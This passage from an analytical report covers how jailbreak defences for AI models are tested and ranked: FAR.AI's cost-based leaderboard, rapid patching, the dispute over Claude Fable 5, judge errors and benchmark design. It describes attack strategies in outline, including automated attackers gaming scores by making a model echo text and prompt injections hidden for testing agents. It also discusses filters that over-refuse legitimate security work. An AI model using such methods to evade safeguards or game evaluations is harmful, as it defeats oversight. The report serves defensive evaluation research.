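3. They ran it on all 72 requests for that domain and called it universal if it worked on at least 75%.

This saved money, because most combinations failed after a few requests. The results were:

| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random | Universal, out of 500 expert-chosen | Average cost of finding one at random |
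|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference with the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model, so even these figures do not describe an adaptive attacker. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in the test.

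The estimated price of a jailbreak depends on what we assume the attacker does. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. This is an average, calculated by dividing the testers' total spending by the number of jailbreaks they found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who wants only one reliable jailbreak, allowing for near-duplicates among the successful combinations. For the same model and domain, she pays $206 if she screens candidates cheaply first and $954 if she fully tests every one. The ranking of the models stays the same under all the assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, so it is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

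All of these prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They cover the fees for using the models, but not the work of collecting 67 techniques and writing software to combine them. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without the toolkit, the figures show only which models are harder to break.

Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models, including the two weak ones, but the automated judge may have missed some. When people checked the judge against 600 answers, they found that it had missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. A positive result was still possible, since the expert's combinations produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

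### What it means that two models held

FAR.AI says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 combinations worked on at least 75% of the requests in any domain. A combination that worked on 40% would not have counted, although it might have been enough for someone with one particular question.

The $14,000 is a statistical estimate. If 1,000 random combinations contain no universal jailbreak, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are universal. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need to try at least 333 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of bound into dollars. The estimate doesn't cover attackers who use another method, so it is not a minimum price for breaking the model.

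GPT-5.5 withstood FAR.AI's test, but UK AISI's experts had needed only six hours to break it. They had also broken versions of GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI changed the safeguards after those tests, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger ones. But even at $500 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000, far below $14,000.

The most likely reason for the gap is that FAR.AI left out every attack that revises itself in response to the target. Timm and colleagues explain that such attacks cost too much to run for so many combinations and requests, but acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this, finding that fixed attacks that disguise a request almost never worked on either model and that adaptive attacks accounted for most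 of the remaining successes.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes the test as a minimum that any deployed model ought to meet. Under the accompanying Minimal Standard for Safeguards, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, and FAR.AI does not present the test as a certificate of security. The standard requires only defences that several developers have described publicly and already use, so a model that fails it is open to attacks that other companies know how to stop.

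A static test is a sensible way to set a minimum. It is less useful at the top of the ranking, where two models have the same score and nobody can tell from the score which is stronger.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. OpenAI and Google have since released successors to the models in the July ranking. Gray Swan's results for those successors can't be added to FAR.AI's list, because Gray Swan measures the chance that an attempt succeeds, while FAR.AI measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In a separate test in November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under a single fixed attack (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026).

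### Repairing the defence after a break

Some researchers would judge a defence partly by how quickly its owner can repair it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) take one example of each jailbreak strategy, use a language model to generate many similar ones, and train a filter on the results. Their best method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks of the same kind and more than 15 on less similar ones. A 15-fold reduction would turn a 60% success rate into 4%.

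A company that can do this does not have to anticipate every attack. Attackers also have to keep spending time and money on new jailbreaks, since each one soon stops working. But repairs have to be fast compared with the search for a new attack. If an expert needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak and the company needs a day to block it, one person working full time can keep a working jailbreak available. If repairs did not make the next jailbreak harder to find, each replacement found by random search against Grok 4.5 would cost about $58.

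Repairs may make jailbreaking only slightly harder. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks that UK AISI had reported on GPT-5.6, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

Then there is the harm done before the repair. Suppose attackers get u harmful answers a day, the company takes d days to notice, and it needs another r days to block the attack. The number of harmful answers is then

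u × (d + r).

If attackers get 200 answers a day, and the company takes five days to notice the problem and one day to repair it, attackers get 1,200 answers in total. Cutting the repair time to an hour still leaves about 1,008, because most of the delay comes before the company notices.

Companies often depend on outsiders to report jailbreaks but don't make reporting easy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that procedures differ between companies and that confidentiality agreements can prevent researchers from publishing what they find. The usual legal protection for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Someone who intends to use a jailbreak for a serious crime also has a strong reason not to report it.

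Whether 1,200 harmful answers are tolerable depends on what they contain. If they are drafts of scam emails, a quick repair prevents most of the damage the attack would have done over the following year. If one of them is a missing step in making a weapon, the repair comes too late because the attacker already has the text. Rapid patching is therefore a useful addition to a defence against frequent, limited harms, but it doesn't adequately replace resistance when a single success could be a disaster.

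### The demand for a model that nobody can jailbreak

In June 2026, the US government treated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a reason to withdraw the model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past its safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. According to the security company F5 (2026), when Amazon's researchers used their technique, Fable 5 pointed out a few software flaws that experts already knew about, and once it also wrote code that demonstrated an exploit.

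On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company objected that a narrow jailbreak, as opposed to a universal one, did not justify the order.

WIRED then reported that the White House had told Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak before releasing it again. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Daniel Park, 2026) summarises that report and the response from security experts, who said that no current technology could meet the demand. Park says the administration treats resistance to jailbreaks as all or nothing, whereas researchers treat it as a matter of degree.

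An absolute standard requires the worst-case success rate, ASR\*(D, B), to be zero for every budget B, and apparently for every request as well. No model that UK AISI has tested would pass, and even if one did meet the standard, no test could prove it. The standard is also stricter than what cryptographers ask of their own systems, since even a concrete security proof allows an attacker a small chance of success within a stated budget.

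An absolute standard also encourages companies to block legitimate work. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask. In her view, the model had worked as intended, and defenders need this kind of help to keep up with attackers. If she is right, the safest way for a company to satisfy the White House would be to refuse to help many security professionals.

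Under a cost-based standard, evaluators would measure how much time and money Amazon's researchers needed, how many kinds of request their technique worked on, and how much the answers would help an attacker who had other tools. They would also compare models. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after access had returned, and failed to break it, but they broke two competing models for under $300 each. The June order applied only to Anthropic, and an administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as threats to national security. An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so making Fable 5 more expensive to break protects the public less if a model that is cheaper to break offers similar help.

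The government's position has some merit. A more capable model can do more damage when broken, so a price that is high enough for one model may be too low for another. A defence can also meet a cost-based standard even though someone will eventually pay to break it. A price of $14,000 would deter most vandals, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Once someone has published a working jailbreak, others can use it without paying that price.

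Setting the required price therefore means judging harm as well as measuring security. For fraud, it might be enough for a jailbreak to cost more than the attacker expects to earn. For biological weapons, any price an individual could pay may be too low, and a regulator might reasonably decide that the model should not offer the capability to the public at all. The regulator could make that decision openly, without asking the company to prove that nobody will ever find a jailbreak.

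## How could a benchmark compare defences when each attack is tailored?

A company choosing between two jailbreak defences wants to know which is harder to break. If a tester runs the same attack on both, the scores are easy to compare, but the attack may be weak against one or both. If she tailors an attack to each defence, she will probably get closer to each defence's worst case, but the scores will also depend on how good she is at attacking each kind of defence.

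Any test gives only a lower bound, so her measured attack success rate (ASR) falls short of the worst case by some unknown amount. For two defences,

difference in measured ASR = difference in worst-case ASR − difference in shortfall.

Suppose the best possible attacks succeed 90% of the time against a filter and 95% against a retrained model. If the tester's attacks fall 5 points short on the filter and 45 points short on the retrained model, she reports 85% and 50%, and the retrained model looks far stronger even though it is the weaker defence. To rank the two correctly, she needs to fall short by about the same amount on both, even if she never finds the best attack on either. That is hard to check, because nobody knows how often the best possible attacks would succeed.

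Nasr and colleagues say their figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses", since the benchmark and the type of attack varied. But most of the defences against prompt injection faced the same evolutionary search on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, which makes those results easier to compare. On Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 25% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 33% against Model Armor. The search reversed that ranking, succeeding 100% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 82% against Model Armor.

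### One automated attack for every defence

Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem and partly solved it with a standard attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even researchers who tried to follow the published advice on testing often made mistakes, because they had to tune the attack for each new defence. One classifier produced such large outputs that its gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere, and the usual attack failed. Dividing the outputs by a constant let the attack work without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

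Croce and Hein's answer, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and requires no tuning by the tester. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but one case, accuracy under a version that used slightly more computation was lower than the original paper had reported. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defences and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy known from any attack. A reader can use the AutoAttack figure to compare defences and the other figure to see whether a different attack has lowered a defence's accuracy further.

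A standard attack suits image classifiers because every defence can face the same limit on pixel changes, and a program can check whether the label is wrong. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (June 2026), Limbach and colleagues try to build an equivalent for language models. They think a standard attack should be cheap and black-box, use few queries, and improve with more computing power. It should obtain seriously harmful answers, rather than answers that barely avoid being refusals. It should also carry over to new requests and new models, take little manual work to set up, and adjust itself using the target's responses.

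They call an attack with the last property "adapting", and reserve "adaptive" for attacks designed by hand for a particular defence. Their own attack is adapting. It uses the same procedure for every defence, training a language model to write attack prompts.

Limbach and colleagues gave their attack and most of its rivals the same budget, 512 answers from the target model per request. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, training the attacker on 60 and holding back 40 to test it. The table shows the ASR on those 40 for Llama 3 8B and for three versions of it that researchers had retrained to resist attack:

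| Version of Llama 3 8B | White-box search (GCG) | Repeated random variation | Earlier trained attacker | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 60% | 72% | 68% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 12% | 17% | 72% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 0% | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 45% | 53% |

Circuit Breakers looks like the best of the three defences under the earlier trained attacker and the worst under the new attack. This ranking reversed even though all the attacks had the same budget, so equal budgets do not guarantee equal shortfalls. The new attack probably has a shortfall too, since Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, though on different requests. The two kinds of adversarial training, at 45% and 53%, differ by only three requests out of 40, which is too few to rank them.

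The attack also worked on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter. With 128 tries per request, it succeeded on 85% of requests when trained on that model and 92.5% when trained on a different one. The better of two earlier attacks succeeded on 27.5%. Limbach and colleagues had first planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account even though they had a research grant for this kind of work. A standard test of closed models therefore needs the companies' permission.

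An attacker trained on one model does poorly on another that is much easier or harder to break, so a benchmark would sometimes have to retrain the attacker for each defence. The budget of 512 for a held-out request doesn't include what the attacker used while learning on the other 60 requests.

A standard attack is also easy to prepare for. Limbach and colleagues intend to release their code and trained attackers, which a developer could use to produce thousands of attack prompts and train a filter on them. The filter would then score well mainly because it had seen this attack before. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target. A benchmark can make such preparation less useful by retraining the attacker on each finished defence and keeping the test requests secret.

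### Outside teams with equal time

A benchmark could instead hire teams to tailor the attacks and give each one the same hours, computing power and documentation. The documentation should include each defence's full design and code, so that a defence doesn't gain points by being hard to understand.

Equal time doesn't remove differences in skill between teams, but a benchmark can separate these from differences between defences by having every team attack every defence. Suppose one team breaks a filter on 80% of requests and another breaks a retrained model on 50%. The filter may be weaker, or the team attacking it may be better. If both teams attack both defences, the stronger team might score 80% on the filter and 70% on the retrained model, while the weaker team scores 60% and 50%. The filter then does worse by 10 points against both teams. If the teams' results disagree about which defence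 is weaker, the benchmark should report a tie or bring in more teams. Half the teams should start with each defence, because a team may learn something from one that helps with the other.

Such tests are expensive. Four teams that each spend 40 hours per defence on ten defences need 1,600 hours in total, which costs $800,000 at $500 an hour. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to make manual attacks easier by releasing their code, giving people a simple way to query the defence, and spending some time trying to break it themselves.

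Developers can exploit this arrangement by choosing teams that have little experience with their kind of defence, or by supplying documentation that takes most of the 40 hours to read. The organisers should assign the teams and check the documentation before the 40 hours begin. They should also watch for conflicts of interest. Rival designers can be useful attackers, as they were in NIST's cipher contests, but a team with its own defence in the ranking shouldn't be the only one attacking a rival's.

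### Open contests and bounties

An open contest attracts more attackers than a benchmark could hire, but the prizes influence where they choose to focus their effort. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus one point per token, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. The organisers wanted to encourage new ideas, but these rules also rewarded people for shortening attacks that already worked, which doesn't help to rank defences.

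The results were hard to turn into a ranking because participants as a group beat every challenge and the success rate per submission was erratic. That rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro when MELON was switched on, but rose from 1.9% to 2.4% for one version of GPT-5.

A contest designed to rank defences would assign participants to defences at random and give everyone the same number of attempts on each. Nasr and colleagues say equal attempts would have made their comparison of people with automated search more reliable. The organisers could then compare how many attempts participants needed to first break each defence, which would still differ between defences even if they eventually broke them all.

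Participants may open several accounts, share prompts, or flood the contest with automatic submissions. They may also attack the scoring program instead of the defence. The contest's automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals. A developer who sees the submissions could quietly block them one by one, so the organisers need to freeze each defence before the contest begins.

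A bounty pays anyone who reports a working jailbreak. Two defences with unclaimed bounties are comparable only if the bounties offered the same reward, for the same length of time, to the same people. Even then, someone may have found a jailbreak and not reported it because it was worth more to them than the reward.

### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent could combine the advantages of a standard attack and a human team. The benchmark would give the same agent each defence's paper and code and a fixed budget to develop an attack, so every defence would face a tailored attack from the same attacker. The reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker model read part of each defence's paper, was a step in this direction.

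AI agents can already do some of this work. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents read a paper about a known attack and write a version that runs in a shared test framework. Each attack takes 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the reproduced ASR averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published one, but high and low results partly cancel out in that average. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. Benchmarks usually go out of date because engineers need weeks or months to add each new attack, and a system like this could keep them current. But it reproduces published attacks and does not design new ones for a particular defence.

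Using one agent would not make the shortfalls equal, because an agent may be much better at getting past filters than at attacking retrained models. Results also vary between runs, so the benchmark should run the agent several times on each defence and report the best result and the spread. When a better agent comes out, the organisers would have to retest the old defences, because otherwise the newest entries would face the strongest attacker.

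Agents can also raise their score without breaking the defence. In the test against StruQ, the goal was to make the model print a chosen phrase. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained discovered that repeating a piece of text many times made the model likely to echo it, which raised the score but revealed nothing about the defence.

A developer could cheat by hiding a prompt injection for the testing agent in the defence's code or documentation. A simpler method is to run the same agent privately and fix each weakness it finds before entering the benchmark. This raises the score more than it improves the defence, because the next attacker won't search in the same way. The organisers could keep the agent's instructions and tools secret, and have a human team attack the top-ranked defences.

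### When two success rates measure the same thing

Choosing attackers fairly doesn't make two attack success rates comparable if they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing them. The quantities the tests are meant to estimate must be comparable, and each test must estimate its quantity accurately.

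They compare the first condition to a medical trial, where it would be wrong to judge a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate. Jailbreak researchers make comparisons of this kind. One paper reported an attack success rate on Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The paper collected 392 answers to each request for its own attack and picked the most promising, but collected only one for GCG.

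Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent 160 plainly worded requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, with the model's randomness set very high, and got at least one successful answer to 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same requests, although with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who counts the best of many tries also report the success rate of plain repetition over the same number of tries.

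Luo and Han compare 19 attacks and 15 defences, giving every attack within a group of similar attacks the same number of queries. A request counts as broken if any of those queries succeeds, and an attack with several variants must divide its queries among them. With five tries each, three attacks that ask the model to play a fixed character never succeeded against GPT-4o, while the control, plain repetition, succeeded on 7% of requests. None of the attacks was tailored to a defence, so the study shows how to make attacks comparable but doesn't show how to make them strong.

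The choice of requests also affects how defences compare. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A defence that sensibly allows such questions would look weaker than one that blocks them.

### How judges distort the ranking

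A judge that makes mistakes can change a ranking even if it is equally accurate for every defence. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected ASR for a single try as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet it gives one system an ASR of 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other.

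If people have measured both error rates for each defence, the tester can work backwards:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Both systems then come out at 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack.

A judge's errors inflate the measured attack success rate more when an attack gets many tries at each prompt and needs only one success. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, then 512 tries per prompt against a model that always refuses will produce a measured rate of about 99%.

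Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how often this kind of error occurs. Of 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had labelled harmful, human raters found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. On one small model, the attack with the highest measured ASR had the lowest after correction. That attack can make up to 10,000 tries per request, which gives the judge many chances to err. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes unanimously wrong.

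Limbach and colleagues had one team member rate answers without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. Against these ratings, automatic judges overstated the attack success rate by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 20% into about 63%. The team's own attack stayed well ahead of the others after correction for this error, so its lead came mostly from answers that were actually harmful.

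*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) reports more encouraging results for judges. It compares six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failures as successes. StrongReject came next, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement.

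These results are compatible with those of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which tested judges only on answers that another judge had already counted as successes. One of Mu's sets also includes ordinary refusals, which are easy to judge. An adaptive attacker with many tries will tend to produce answers that are hard to judge. High agreement can also be misleading when most attacks fail. Only 73 of the 330 answers in Mu's other set were successes, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench scored 85.5% on that set, but more than a third of the successes it counted were false.

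Researchers may also unintentionally favour a judge they built. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *JailMeter* that their own judge was 97.27% accurate on those same 330 answers, which they had collected and labelled. In Mu's comparison, that judge scored below JADES, which reached 95.2%. Part of the difference may arise because Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying language model.

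Human raters, too, need a shared definition of a successful attack, and the benchmark has to set it before anyone attacks. Huang and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is complete, clear and on topic. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counted partial help, and they counted instructions that wouldn't work, as long as the model was trying to comply.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of apparent successes are real, ten of them will include at least one real success 92% of the time, if the judge's errors are independent. They may not be, because a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request may also misclassify similar answers. Limbach and colleagues' correction makes the same assumption, so it may still overstate the ASR. A safer rule would require the attacker to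 submit one answer per request for people to rate, which for 200 requests would mean only 200 answers to read for each defence.

### Equal false refusals before any ranking

A benchmark should compare defences at the same false refusal rate, because most filters can lower their ASR by blocking more. Suppose one filter has an adaptive ASR of 40% and blocks 2% of legitimate requests, while another has an ASR of 25% and blocks 15%. The organisers relax the stricter filter until it also blocks 2%, then let the attackers adapt again, because the best attack on the relaxed filter may be different. If the relaxed filter's ASR is now 55%, it is the weaker of the two at a setting that a company might use.

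The rate also has to be measured on enough legitimate requests. If a filter blocks 10 out of 500, its true rate could be from about 1% to 4%. The requests should come from people the defence is likely to inconvenience, such as chemistry students for a chemistry filter. Developers shouldn't see the requests beforehand.

Some defences, such as a retrained model, have no threshold to adjust, so their false refusal rate is fixed. The organisers can compare such a defence with a filter set to the same rate, or call it better only if it has both a lower ASR and fewer false refusals.

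Luo and Han use a looser version of this rule. Before testing any defence against attacks, they measure how much it lowers the quality of answers to normal requests, and within each group they keep the four configurations that lower it least. The remaining configurations can still differ in how much they refuse.

### What AISI's principles settle

The UK AI Security Institute has published a general procedure for testing safeguards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to AI developers:

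1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably with the attackers they are meant to stop and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous people from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from expert attacks, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or review it.
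4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make a once adequate defence inadequate.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification. AISI sees value in letting outsiders criticise it and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

This procedure makes a developer commit to a claim that others can check. But AISI's outline sets no attack budget or pass mark, and gives no method for ranking different companies' safeguards. Developers can also derive the requirements from their own policies, so two companies can both meet their requirements after very different tests. The outline allows static tests as one kind of evidence but does not specify how much weight they should have relative to expert attacks. AISI has since published an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, in *Making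 safeguard evaluations actionable*.

### A report form, filled in for two defences

A standard report could supply what is missing. The example below compares two invented defences, Larch and Rowan, on the same chatbot. Larch is an input filter trained on published jailbreaks. Rowan reads each question together with the chatbot's draft answer.

| Entry | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer wants usable help with 200 listed harmful requests | Same |
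| Attacker's knowledge | Full design, code and training data | Same |
| Feedback | The answer or the word "blocked", without scores | Same |
| Budget for each team | 40 hours, $5,000 of computing, 500 queries per request | Same |
| Who attacked | Two outside teams, which took the defences in opposite orders | Same |
| Static ASR | 2% (35% without a defence) | 9% (35% without a defence) |
| Adaptive ASR, both teams combined | 78% (96% without a defence) | 41% (96% without a defence) |
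| Adaptive ASR, each team | 74% and 61% | 38% and 29% |
| False refusals | 2% of 500 legitimate requests | 2% of 500 legitimate requests |
| Judge error | Automatic judge gave 84%, human raters 78% | Automatic judge gave 52%, human raters 41% |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027, or any earlier change to the chatbot or filter | Same |

Larch does better than Rowan on the static test but worse on the adaptive one, probably because Larch's developers trained it on prompts like those in the static test. Both tests used attacks that worked when there was no defence, so the low static scores are at least evidence of how well the defences block the old prompts.

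Rowan was harder for these attackers to break on this budget. Both teams did about twice as well against Larch as against Rowan, so the result doesn't depend on which team was better. Sampling error can't explain the 37-point gap, because with 200 requests the combined rates could be off by only about 6 or 7 points. The two defences also have the same measured false refusal rate, so Rowan's advantage didn't come from refusing more legitimate questions.

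The reader can't conclude that Rowan is secure. It failed on 41% of requests, and a better attack could raise that figure. With ten times the budget, the ranking might reverse if the teams were close to a general method for beating Rowan when their time ran out. The reader also can't compare Rowan's 41% with a 30% that other people measured for a third defence, unless the same teams attack both defences or the benchmark gives both groups of attackers a common defence to attack.

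The better choice for a company depends partly on who its attackers are. If x is the share of attackers who adapt and the rest use old prompts, Larch lets through 2% + 76% × x of the attacks and Rowan lets through 9% + 32% × x. Larch does better if fewer than about 16% of attackers adapt. A company worried about casual misuse might prefer Larch, while one that fears a single expert should prefer Rowan, though relying on either would be unwise.

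The expiry date prevents readers from treating an old score as current. Six months is arbitrary, and a much stronger public attack should end the period early. The organisers would then repeat the adaptive test on both defences, since retesting only one would again mean comparing scores from different attackers.
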